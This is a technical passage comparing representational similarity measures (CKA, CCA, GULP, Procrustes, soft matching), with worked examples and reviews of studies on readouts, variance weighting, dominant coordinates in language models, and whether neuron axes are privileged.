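The readout behind CKA has a = 0, so each unit's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target, whatever the other units do. Apart from overall scale, a ridge readout approaches this solution as its penalty grows. A high CKA score therefore means that heavily penalised readouts agree on average, but an unpenalised readout may still recover quantities from one layer that it can't recover from the other.

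*Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) extends GULP to some nonlinear readouts. It replaces the inner product between two activation vectors with another kernel function and penalises the readout accordingly. The distance between two representations is then zero exactly when the kernel function has the same value in both representations for every pair of inputs. A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between activation vectors, so the measure is invariant to rotations and translations but not to stretches. Allowing nonlinear readouts therefore enlarges the invariance group only when those readouts can undo more changes without a larger penalty.

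### GULP's guarantee

Boix-Adserà and colleagues designed the GULP distance to cover every prediction task, so that nobody has to pick tasks by hand. They centre both representations and scale each to a total variance of 1. For a given target, they fit a ridge readout to each representation and take the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions. GULP is the largest such difference over all targets whose mean square is at most 1.

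The formula they derive, ‖K_X − K_Y‖, is in general larger than this maximum. Their proof moves the maximum inside an average over inputs, which in effect allows a different worst target for each input. The largest difference for any single target is the largest absolute eigenvalue of K_X − K_Y, whereas the formula gives the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

The rhombus X and the earlier network W, which doesn't encode the long diagonal, show the gap. With b = 0.1, the worst target is that diagonal, for which the predictions differ by 0.90. The formula gives 1.28, so for uncorrelated targets with variance 1, the root-mean-square difference is 1.28/√4, or 0.64.

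The guarantee still holds, because the formula can overstate the difference between readouts but not understate it. If the computed distance is small, ridge readouts with that penalty make similar predictions for every target of bounded size. A large distance is less informative, since it can come from many small differences that don't add up for any single target.

To test GULP, Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed distances between 37 pretrained image classifiers from 10,000 images. They then drew random labels for 5,000 images from a normal distribution, fitted a ridge readout to each network, and measured how much the predictions for 3,000 other images differed between networks. At every ridge penalty they tried, the GULP distance with the same penalty ranked the pairs of networks most similarly to the differences in prediction, ahead of CKA, CCA and projection-weighted CCA.

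Random labels are almost exactly the uncorrelated targets that the formula assumes, so this experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how GULP performs on realistic tasks. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, GULP failed to predict differences in performance. Its guarantee covers squared-error regression, and classification methods such as logistic regression evidently need a separate guarantee.

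### Procrustes distance and readout distance

The Procrustes distance involves no readout, but Harvey and colleagues prove that it limits how far readouts can differ. Their result concerns the tables X̃ = XG^(−1/2)/√n and Ỹ, defined the same way from Y, so that X̃X̃ᵀ = K_X and ỸỸᵀ = K_Y. When a = 0, this transformation only rescales X.

Let P be the Procrustes distance between X̃ and Ỹ, let D² be the average squared readout distance ‖K_X − K_Y‖², and let α and β be the traces of the two kernels. The participation ratio R is the squared sum of the absolute eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y divided by the sum of their squares. It is roughly the number of directions over which the difference between the kernels spreads. The bounds are

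P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (2(α + β)P² − P⁴)/R.

The upper bound shows that a small Procrustes distance implies a small readout distance, because R is never below 1. The lower bound gives P² ≤ √R · D, so a small readout distance implies a small Procrustes distance only when R is small. Harvey and colleagues link this asymmetry to Cloos and colleagues' finding that, in practice, high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA.

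D² can also be small when two representations share nothing. As an extreme case, suppose K_X gives 50 directions a weight of 1/50 each, and K_Y does the same for 50 directions at right angles to them. P² then takes its maximum value of 2, but D² is only 0.04.

This distance is small because the predictions are small, not because the readouts agree. The average squared length of each prediction is 0.02, so D² is as large as it would be for two unrelated predictions of that size. CKA, which divides by the size of the predictions, would be 0. An unnormalised readout distance is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the predictions.

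### Which targets should count?

The averages so far assume that target values at different inputs are uncorrelated. Two nearly identical photographs are then as likely to have opposite target values as equal ones, which is not true of most quantities people want to read out. When inputs far outnumber units, a readout also cannot recover most such targets from either representation.

If the targets have covariance K_z, the average agreement becomes tr(K_X K_z K_Y). For a large set of possible inputs, Harvey and colleagues suggest drawing targets from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that can give similar inputs similar values.

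Restricting the targets also makes the measure ignore more differences. If the long diagonal of the rhombus is the only target, tripling the gain of unit 2 changes none of the predictions. But if we first rotate the rhombus by 45 degrees, the same gain change affects them. The ignored differences depend on both the targets and the representation, so no fixed group of transformations describes them.

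Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025), in *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, took targets from fMRI responses in V4, a region of the visual cortex, recorded while one person viewed 1,000 photographs. Each small volume of tissue in the scan supplied one target. They compared 56 trained and untrained networks, and the trained ones formed clusters similar to those that CKA gives. This is some support for CKA as a default when the relevant targets are unknown, although it rests on one brain region and on comparing clusters by eye.

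They also looked for the target on which two representations agree least, which is the eigenvector of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X) with the smallest eigenvalue. For the image classifier AlexNet and V4, this target seemed to sort the photographs partly by colour and partly by meaning. Such a target can be more informative than an average score because it identifies a quantity that the two systems encode differently.

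### Decodable information and used information

A readout shows what information is available in a layer, but the network may not use it. If unit 2 of the rhombus has outgoing weights of zero, a readout can still recover the short diagonal, even though it has no effect on the output. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) counts activity as representing a quantity only if it carries information about that quantity and later processes rely on that information. Braun and colleagues raise a related problem for brain data. Researchers often take accurate linear prediction of one system from another as a sign that the two process information similarly, but the same representation can support different functions.

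In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared the information available in a layer with the information the network uses, in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each image class, they divided a layer's units into 16 groups of equal size. The groups differed in average activation and in selectivity, meaning how much more strongly the units responded to that class than to others. They then measured how well a linear readout of each group could identify the class. They also ablated each group, setting its activations to zero, and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

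Readouts worked well both for units that strongly preferred the class and for units that strongly preferred other classes. But removing the units that preferred other classes had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. Removing units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, removing that group lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases. For juncos, a kind of bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

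Part of this mismatch may come from the method of ablation. Units that prefer other classes are presumably often near zero on images of the class in question, so setting them to zero changes little, whereas it changes highly active units a lot. A readout can use those near-zero activations as evidence for the class, and ablation leaves that evidence in place. The experiment shows that a readout's accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of ablation, but it doesn't prove that the network doesn't use any of the units whose removal does no harm.

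In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) ablated groups of units and checked how well each similarity measure tracked the resulting changes in what a linear readout could recover and in the network's own performance. Every measure they tested was more sensitive to the change in what a readout could recover than to the change in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA, but their advantage shrank when the criterion was network performance.

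This result is expected under the readout framework, because CKA and CCA average over all targets, whereas a network's later layers compute one particular function of the activations. Claims about what the network uses therefore need evidence from interventions on the network, which no choice among invertible linear, orthogonal or permutation invariance can provide.

### Replacing linear readouts with a chosen family

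The later layers of a network are usually nonlinear, so linear readouts may also miss information that the network can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) lets the analyst choose the readouts. It builds on usable information, which is defined relative to a predictive family, a set of functions that a reader of the representation can compute. The usable information about a target is how much access to the representation lowers the best cross-entropy loss the family can achieve. Information that no member of the family can extract counts as zero.

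Almudévar and Ortega compare two layers by measuring how well the family of functions can reconstruct each from the other. Under a Gaussian model with fixed variance, cross-entropy becomes squared error, so the score in each direction is the fraction of variance explained, R². They take the lower score because if one layer contains all the information in a second layer and more, the first can predict the second well without being predictable from it. A larger family never lowers the score. With unlimited functions, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and almost any two layers that separate the same inputs would match.

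A predictive family and a penalty fix the invariance group differently. If the family contains all affine maps, two layers that differ by an invertible linear map score 1, as they would under CCA. But applying such a map to one layer can still change a score below 1, because stretching the target changes R². For the rhombus and W, R² is 0.10 when W predicts the rhombus and 0.33 when the rhombus predicts W, and the score is the smaller value, 0.10. Tripling the gain of unit 2 in the rhombus raises the first value to 0.50 and leaves the second at 0.33, so the score becomes 0.33.

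Almudévar and Ortega tested the framework on 58 image classifiers, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. For fully connected networks, they compared standard measures with their own score for a family of approximately orthogonal maps with isotropic scaling. CKA and RSA tracked this score closely (R² = 0.94 and 0.91), and SVCCA tracked it less closely (R² = 0.65). This fits the invariances of CKA and RSA, but the relation is empirical and the study included no transformers.

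The same framework covers stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small fitted map. The readout consists of the second network's late layers and the maps allowed at the join. The increase in loss after stitching measures the usable task information that is in the second network's representation but missing from the first's. Results often differed when the networks swapped roles, so Almudévar and Ortega require good performance in both directions.

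They then compared stitching with reconstruction. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability that stitching preserved at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy. But stitching often succeeded when reconstruction was poor, because it needs only the information relevant to the task. For the same reason, replacing the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with its 20 broader categories generally let stitched networks keep more of their original accuracy.

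Stitching comes closer than a freshly trained readout to testing whether a network uses the information in a representation, because the late layers come from a real network. But it can succeed even when the two representations have little in common. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports successful stitching between models trained on different tasks and kinds of data, and even from clustered random noise into image classifiers. If each cluster corresponds to one class, the fitted map presumably only has to send it to a region that the late layers already assign to that class. Success then shows that the allowed maps can separate the classes, but not whether the two representations share any other information about the images.

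## Should directions along which activations vary little count?

Choosing between invariance to rotations and invariance to invertible linear maps also affects how much each direction of activation space counts. CCA weights every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it, whereas CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance.

Suppose two networks each have two principal directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the same ratio as in the rhombus. In one case, the networks' activations along the high-variance direction are identical on every input, while each network's low-variance direction is uncorrelated with both directions in the other. In the second case, only the low-variance directions match. Each score is then the matched direction's share of the total weight. CKA weights directions by their squared variance, so it is 81/82 in the first case and 1/82 in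 the second.

| Measure | Weight of a direction with variance λ | Only the large direction shared | Only the small direction shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | λ² | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cosine of the best Procrustes alignment | λ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| CCA with a ridge penalty of 1, normalised | (λ/(λ + 1))² | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the first two weights for any number of directions by replacing one principal component with noise of equal variance. Replacing the small component here lowers CKA by 0.01 and the Procrustes cosine by 0.10. Kornblith and colleagues object to the last row of the table because CCA gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

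### Reasons to discount small directions

Large principal components tend to recur when a network is trained again. Kornblith and colleagues tested this with two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different starting points. They wrote each principal direction of the first network as a vector u of values across the inputs, then multiplied it by the second network's matrix of inner products, YYᵀ. If the second network has the same principal direction, the product points along u. It did for the largest directions but not for most of the others. In the 64-unit layer before the classifier, the networks shared about ten directions, which is also the number of classes.

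This test understates how well low-variance directions match. Suppose u correlates at 0.995 with a direction of variance 1 in the second network and at 0.1 with a direction of variance 100. The first match is nearly perfect, but multiplying by YYᵀ amplifies the second component a hundredfold relative to the first, and the result has a cosine of only 0.20 with u. So the experiment is good evidence that high-variance directions recur, but weaker evidence that low-variance ones don't.

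Noise also affects small directions more. Suppose we record the same layer twice, and each recording adds independent noise of variance 1 in every direction. The two recordings of a direction with variance λ then have a correlation of λ/(λ + 1), which is 0.90 for the large direction and 0.50 for the small one. CCA would count both equally. This matters most for brain recordings, because an artificial network usually gives the same activations each time it processes an input.

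Limits on readout weights are another reason, because the ridge penalty for recovering a target of a given size is nine times as high for the small direction as for the large one.

Low-variance directions sometimes add little in practice. When *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reduced language models' activations to their 64 leading principal components, the area under the ROC curve of its linear probes changed by less than 0.01. But these probes projected activations onto the difference between the two classes' means. Along any direction, that difference is at most two standard deviations of the activations if the classes are of equal size, so this kind of probe already gives low-variance directions little weight. A probe that can put large weights on those directions would be a stricter test.

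### Deleting the smallest components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond when a layer loses useful information. They took the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model with 768 units per layer, and deleted its principal components one at a time, smallest first. At each stage they compared the reduced layer with the original and trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. With all components present, the probe was 80 per cent accurate, against 50 per cent for chance.

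They counted a deletion as detectable once it moved the layer further than the average distance between BERT models trained from different random starting points. For CCA they used the projection-weighted version, which already gives some extra weight to directions with large activations and did far better than the unweighted averages.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point | Rank correlation with accuracy loss |
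|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.75 |

By the CKA criterion, then, a layer that keeps only about 23 of its 768 components is still as close to the original as a retrained network is. This is because CKA weights components by their squared variance. When we delete components, CKA with the original is the square root of the share of squared variance that remains. In the two-dimensional example, deleting the low-variance direction leaves CKA at 0.99 and the Procrustes cosine at 0.95.

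The last column of the table comes from a larger experiment that doesn't depend on the baseline. Ding and colleagues took ten BERT models and made 14 versions of each, with between 0 and 767 components deleted. They ranked the versions by distance from the most accurate one and by loss of probe accuracy, then averaged the correlation between the two rankings over the last five layers. CKA again did worst, with the lowest average correlation.

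However, giving small directions more weight may make a measure too sensitive to random initialisation. Projection-weighted CCA put the seventh layers of two models trained from different starting points further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer within one model. When representations varied in both depth and starting point, and no directions were deleted, CKA tracked the accuracy of the sentiment probe best, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialisation adds noise mainly to unimportant components, which CCA may weight too heavily.

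Some of that variation matters for behaviour. One hundred copies of BERT fine-tuned from different random seeds had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but their accuracy on misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Distances between the models' activations on ordinary data correlated with accuracy on the misleading pairs at 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Procrustes came within 0.02 of the best measure on all these tests, which favours an intermediate weighting, at least for BERT.

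Outside language models, a high score can also hide missing information. Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. Even when CKA was close to 1, a classifier recovered the cue less accurately from the adjusted data than from the recordings. The adjusted data came from an optimiser rather than a model of the brain, so the result shows that such a mismatch can occur but doesn't show that it is common.

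### Features that take up little variance

Variance can be a poor guide to how much a network relies on a feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of a binary input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step was a linear classification for each. In the layer before that step, the linear feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5 per cent.

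If each feature occupied a single direction, the easy one would have ten times as much weight as the hard one in the Procrustes cosine and a hundred times as much in CKA. Lampinen and colleagues show this effect with RSA, where a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

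Part of the bias arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features that are more common in the data also take up more variance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and find that they generally persist under different optimisers, dropout and weight decay.

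The other part is that a nonlinear function can have several solutions whose hidden activations are not linearly related, as with the XOR networks. Two networks may therefore both compute the hard feature and still not match in the directions that encode it. Reweighting the directions can't correct this, because the directions themselves differ.

Weighting all directions equally also introduces a bias. The network in the first experiment has two outputs, so its last step uses at most two directions of the layer. If the layer had 64 directions, CCA would give those two 3 per cent of the total weight and the rest to directions that don't affect the output. Lampinen and colleagues therefore doubt that a different measure alone can solve the problem.

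High variance can also be pure noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong random noise, spread over many dimensions, to one of two identical representations. If the original has k dimensions and there are P data points, CKA falls to roughly √(k/P) or less, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 data points. Yamins and Nayebi similarly prove that CKA can tend to zero for networks that compute the same function and meet their weaker definition of alignment.

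### Dominant coordinates in language models

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger activations than the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied how these coordinates affect the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in four models with 768 coordinates each. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99 per cent of the average similarity. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, the similarities computed with one coordinate removed explained only 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones.

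They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's predictions. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Standardising every coordinate brought the similarities between words closer to human judgements.

These coordinates have both a large mean and a large variance. CKA centres the columns, which removes the mean but leaves the variance. Suppose one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and 100 others have 0.1 per cent each. Two networks that share only the first direction have a CKA of 0.9999 and a Procrustes cosine of 0.90, but a mean squared canonical correlation of 0.01.

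Newer models differ widely in how many directions account for most of their variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas those of Llama-3-8B stay below about 40. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while models without them need hundreds. The same CKA score can therefore reflect one or two directions in one model and hundreds in another. In LLaMA-2 chat models, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that CKA between nearby layers closely followed how well their top three components matched, but the match between their top ten did not show the same pattern.

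A dominant coordinate can also distort comparisons of a single feature. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, looked for a direction that represents negation in six language models. They computed one direction for each of four languages by averaging the difference in activations between negative sentences and their positive counterparts. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one coordinate made up 84 to 93 per cent of each direction's squared length. The average cosine between the languages' directions was about 0.96, but it fell to 0.64 and 0.67 when they set that coordinate to zero. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, where the dominant coordinate varied between languages, removing it raised the cosine from 0.54 to 0.64. The Qwen and Llama models had no comparably dominant coordinate.

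Adding or subtracting the negation direction while a model translates can reverse the meaning of the output. Removing the dominant coordinate from this direction changed the intervention's success rate by less than one percentage point on average in all three Gemma models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the coordinate has no causal importance for negation. Their test supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the models' response doesn't require the coordinate, because they rescaled the shortened direction to its original length. In the two larger models, the rescaling made the other components about 2.5 to 3.8 times as large, which could have made up for a small contribution from the missing coordinate.

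Sometimes the problem is how the analyst built the rows of the representation matrix. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) represented words by averaging activations over all their tokens, and found cosine similarities of about 1.000 even for random pairs of words. A single token near the start of the text dominated every average, so leaving out the first token is a better remedy here than reweighting directions.

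Removing or standardising coordinates makes the comparison depend on the axes. In an RMSNorm transformer, one can rotate the residual stream without changing the output, and the rotation spreads a dominant coordinate over many others. Standardising each coordinate then no longer removes its dominance. Removing the leading principal component would give the same result before and after the rotation.

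### Truncation, partial whitening and ridge penalties

Several measures lie between equal weights and CKA's squared variances. SVCCA gives full weight to the leading components, up to a chosen threshold of total variance, and none to the rest. In the two-dimensional example, the large direction has 90 per cent of the variance. With a threshold of 85 per cent, SVCCA keeps only that direction, and the scores are 1 and 0. With 95 per cent, it keeps both, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. A small change in the threshold can thus change the scores substantially. The same threshold may also keep two components in one language model and hundreds in another. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds in their layer-matching test, and none of them revealed the structure of the layers.

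*Partial whitening* changes the weights gradually. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* multiplies the centred activations by αI + (1 − α)C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix and α lies between 0 and 1, and then finds the best rotation. The multiplication changes a direction's standard deviation from s to αs + (1 − α). The method gives a form of CCA at α = 0 and Procrustes at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the standard deviations of 3 and 1 become 2 and 1, and the two scores are 0.80 and 0.20.

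If both networks share a direction with variance λ in each, a ridge penalty κ gives that direction a weight of (λ/(λ + κ))². As κ grows, the normalised score therefore moves from CCA towards CKA. Partial whitening moves from CCA only as far as Procrustes, so it never weights high-variance directions as heavily as CKA does.

Any positive κ or α reduces the invariance group from all invertible linear maps to rotations, plus isotropic scaling if the analyst normalises the activations. But the scores change smoothly, and at κ = 0.001 both scores in the example are still 0.50 to two decimal places. We therefore can't tell how much a measure responds to a stretch just from knowing that it is invariant only to rotations.

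The effect of either parameter also depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply all activations by ten and leave α at 0.5, the partially whitened score for the shared large direction rises from 0.80 to 0.89, closer to the Procrustes value. If we instead keep a ridge penalty of 1, the score falls from 0.76 to 0.50, the CCA value. Analysts therefore need to fix the overall scale before choosing either parameter, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues do for GULP. On their scale, where the total variance is 1, the penalty of 1 in the two-dimensional example becomes 0.1.

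### What should set the parameter?

Kornblith and colleagues briefly considered ridge penalties but set them aside, partly because they had no rule for choosing the penalty κ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues argue that if the question is whether ridge readouts would make similar predictions from two layers, κ should be the penalty those readouts will use. Their experiment with random labels supports this, since the GULP distance tracked the differences between readouts best when its penalty matched theirs.

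When recordings are noisy, researchers can weight each direction according to how reliably they can measure it. If the noise has the same variance κ in every direction, the correlation between repeated recordings along a direction is λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the variance along that direction without noise. Researchers can estimate both variances by showing the same inputs several times.

The number of inputs limits how small the penalty can usefully be. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error of the squared GULP distance that is proportional to 1/(κ³√n), where κ is the penalty and n is the number of inputs. Halving the penalty multiplies this bound by eight, so keeping the same guarantee requires 64 times as many inputs. The bound is a worst case, and actual errors may grow more slowly as the penalty shrinks.

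Choosing the penalty that gives the clearest pattern can lead to circular reasoning. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared networks trained on handwritten digits, a penalty of 10⁻⁶ arranged the networks mainly by the rank of their representation matrices, a penalty of 10⁻² grouped them by depth, and a penalty of 1 gave results similar to those of CKA. All three patterns describe real differences between the networks. But someone who picks a penalty because it groups networks by depth can't then use the grouping as evidence that depth determines what networks represent.

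Variance alone cannot determine the weights if they are meant to reflect which directions the network uses. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network had little variance but determined one of the two outputs. In Timkey and van Schijndel's models, the dominant coordinates had large variance but comparatively little effect on predictions. The weights would have to come from interventions, such as changing the activations along each direction and measuring the effect on the output.

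When neither a readout nor a noise level determines the penalty, analysts can report the score for a range of penalties. In the two-dimensional example, the score starts at 0.50 for both pairs of networks. As the penalty grows, it rises to 0.99 for the pair that shares the large direction and falls to 0.01 for the pair that shares the small one.

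## Do the axes of individual neurons matter?

Rotating activation space doesn't change the variance along any principal direction, so CCA, CKA and the measures between them give the same score wherever the neuron axes lie. If those axes are arbitrary, a measure loses nothing by ignoring them. Researchers who think otherwise often say that a layer has a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture or training makes different from other directions. People use the phrase for three separate claims:

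- The architecture treats neuron axes specially. ReLU acts on each unit separately, for example, so a ReLU layer can absorb permutations and changes of gain but not rotations.
- Features tend to lie along neuron axes, so that single units track recognisable properties of the input.
- Independently trained networks converge on the same axes, so that a unit in one network has a counterpart in the other.

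Only convergence directly makes a rotation-invariant measure miss agreement between networks. Suppose one network represents rectangles with a unit for log width and a unit for log height, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A second network has a unit for log area (their sum) and a unit for log aspect ratio (their difference). All four units have a clear meaning, and both networks may apply a ReLU to them. The two representations differ only by an orthogonal transformation and a change of scale, so their CKA is 1, but the best one-to-one matching of units has a mean correlation of only 0.71. A third network that also has units for log width and log height has a matched correlation of 1 with the first. Their CKA is also 1, so CKA can't distinguish this pair, which shares its units, from the first pair, which doesn't.

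Convergence doesn't require interpretable units either, since two networks could share units that respond to the same obscure mixture of properties. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) treats recurrence across systems and alignment with interpretable features as independent claims.

### Matching units in layers of different width

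Testing for convergence requires a measure that ignores the order of the units but not rotations. One-to-one matching does this, but only for layers of equal width. An alternative is to pair every unit in the first layer with its most correlated partner in the second and let several units share a partner. Khosla and Williams point out that a wide layer then looks similar to almost everything.

Their soft matching distance instead lets units split. If X has p units and Y has q, each unit of X has a mass of 1/p to send, and each unit of Y must receive 1/q. A plan P lists the amount Pᵢⱼ that unit i sends to unit j, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

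d(X, Y) = min over P of √(Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are columns of X and Y. This is an optimal transport problem, the mathematics of moving goods between warehouses at the lowest cost. The distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. When p = q, there is always a cheapest plan that splits no unit, so the result is the one-to-one matching distance divided by √p.

If we centre the columns and scale them to unit length, ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² equals 2 − 2rᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two units. The transport plan P that minimises Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² therefore also maximises Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ, the soft matching correlation.

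For example, suppose a layer V has three units: the two units of the rhombus X and the second unit of W, the earlier network that shares only the short diagonal with X. Every unit of X and W has a perfect match in V, so best-partner matching scores both layers at 1 against V, although they score only 0.5 against each other. Under soft matching, each unit of X has a mass of 1/2, but its match in V can receive only 1/3. The rest has to go to an uncorrelated unit, so X scores 0.67 against V, as does W.

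Soft matching is invariant to permuting units and to duplicating every unit the same number of times, but duplicating only some units changes the distance. The correlation version is also invariant to positive gains, so it covers all the exact symmetries of a ReLU layer of fixed width.

### The rotation test

A matched correlation of, say, 0.3 isn't enough to tell whether the axes matter, because a shared geometry alone produces some agreement between units. In the extreme case where all activations vary along a single direction, any two units correlate at 1 or −1, whatever the axes.

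Khosla and Williams separate the two effects by replacing X with XQ, where Q is a random rotation, and matching the units again. This preserves the geometry. Agreement falls if the two networks have converged on similar axes, but stays the same on average if their axes are randomly related. Fractional powers Q^α, with α between 0 and 1, move the representation gradually from its native axes to random ones.

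The test used convolutional networks trained to classify small images. Agreement fell steadily as rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This held for two ResNet20 networks with different starting points, for a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

One weakness of this test is that it uses signed correlations. Suppose every unit in both layers rises with one shared signal, such as image contrast, and is otherwise unrelated to every unit in the other network. All native pairs then correlate positively. After a random rotation, about half the rotated units fall as the signal rises, and the matching has to include them, so the score drops even though no unit has a particular counterpart. This could happen in layers recorded after a ReLU, where all activations are non-negative. Matching on absolute correlations, as de Varda and colleagues do, avoids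 the problem.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the approach to brain data and to networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. But for fMRI data, the axes belong to voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. Consistent voxel axes show that the brain's spatial layout recurs, which is a weaker result than showing that single neurons recur.

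Soft matching can also change the ranking of models of the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with three visual pathways. Linear prediction gave all the combinations similar scores. With soft matching, the classifiers scored highest on the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, and convolutional networks matched that pathway better than transformers did. Khosla and Williams note that this fits common intuitions, but no independent evidence shows that the new ranking is correct.

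### Axes that matter but don't converge

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about convergence. They first confirmed that the axes matter within a network. Starting from a convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, they applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations. Error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, so a trained layer with the wrong axes was little more useful to later layers than an untrained one.

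They then trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different starting points, at widths up to 32 times the original, and found the one-to-one matching with the highest correlation. The matched correlation stayed nearly constant and far from 1 as width grew.

This was surprising because earlier work had found that averaging the weights of two networks, after matching their units, reduces accuracy less when the networks are wider. One explanation was that two wide networks have more similar neurons than two narrow ones. Brown and colleagues tested another explanation, that wide networks are more robust to noise. They found that averaging a trained network with a random one also reduced accuracy less at larger widths, which supports their explanation.

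They also found that two trained networks had a lower matched correlation than two untrained ones at every width except the narrowest, and took this as evidence against convergence. But the matched correlation depends on geometry as well as axes. If activations in untrained networks vary along only a few directions, many pairs of units will correlate strongly. Training could then lower the correlation by adding directions, even while it brings the axes closer together.

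De Varda and colleagues found this pattern in language models. They followed pairs of Pythia models through training, where the two models in each pair differed only in random seed and data order. In four of the five sizes, matched agreement peaked between about steps 500 and 2,000, then dropped and only partly recovered. Over training, the advantage of native axes over randomly rotated ones increased in all five sizes, from an average of 0.003 to 0.014. So a flat or falling matched correlation is compatible with some convergence, although Brown and colleagues are clearly right that the networks don't arrive at a unique set of axes.

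The early layers seem to influence which axes a network adopts. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from scratch, the matched correlation in later layers was significantly higher. This held for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with residual connections, and for vision transformers. Many sets of axes may therefore work equally well.

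### The rotation test in twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of twelve language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They used one set of sentences to pair each target unit with its best partner in the source model and another set to measure the correlation between paired units. This kind of matching favors wide source layers, but the comparison is still fair because rotation doesn't change the width.

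With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average agreement between models was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Agreement was higher with native axes in all twelve pairs. A second Pythia-160M trained from another seed had a higher native agreement, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount, so the effect wasn't specific to models with the same architecture.

They repeated the test with two other kinds of target. For fMRI recordings from people reading sentences, they looked for the model unit that best predicted each voxel. The other targets were linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is.

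| Target | Native minus random agreement | Comparisons with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Units of Pythia-160M | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| fMRI, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| fMRI, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
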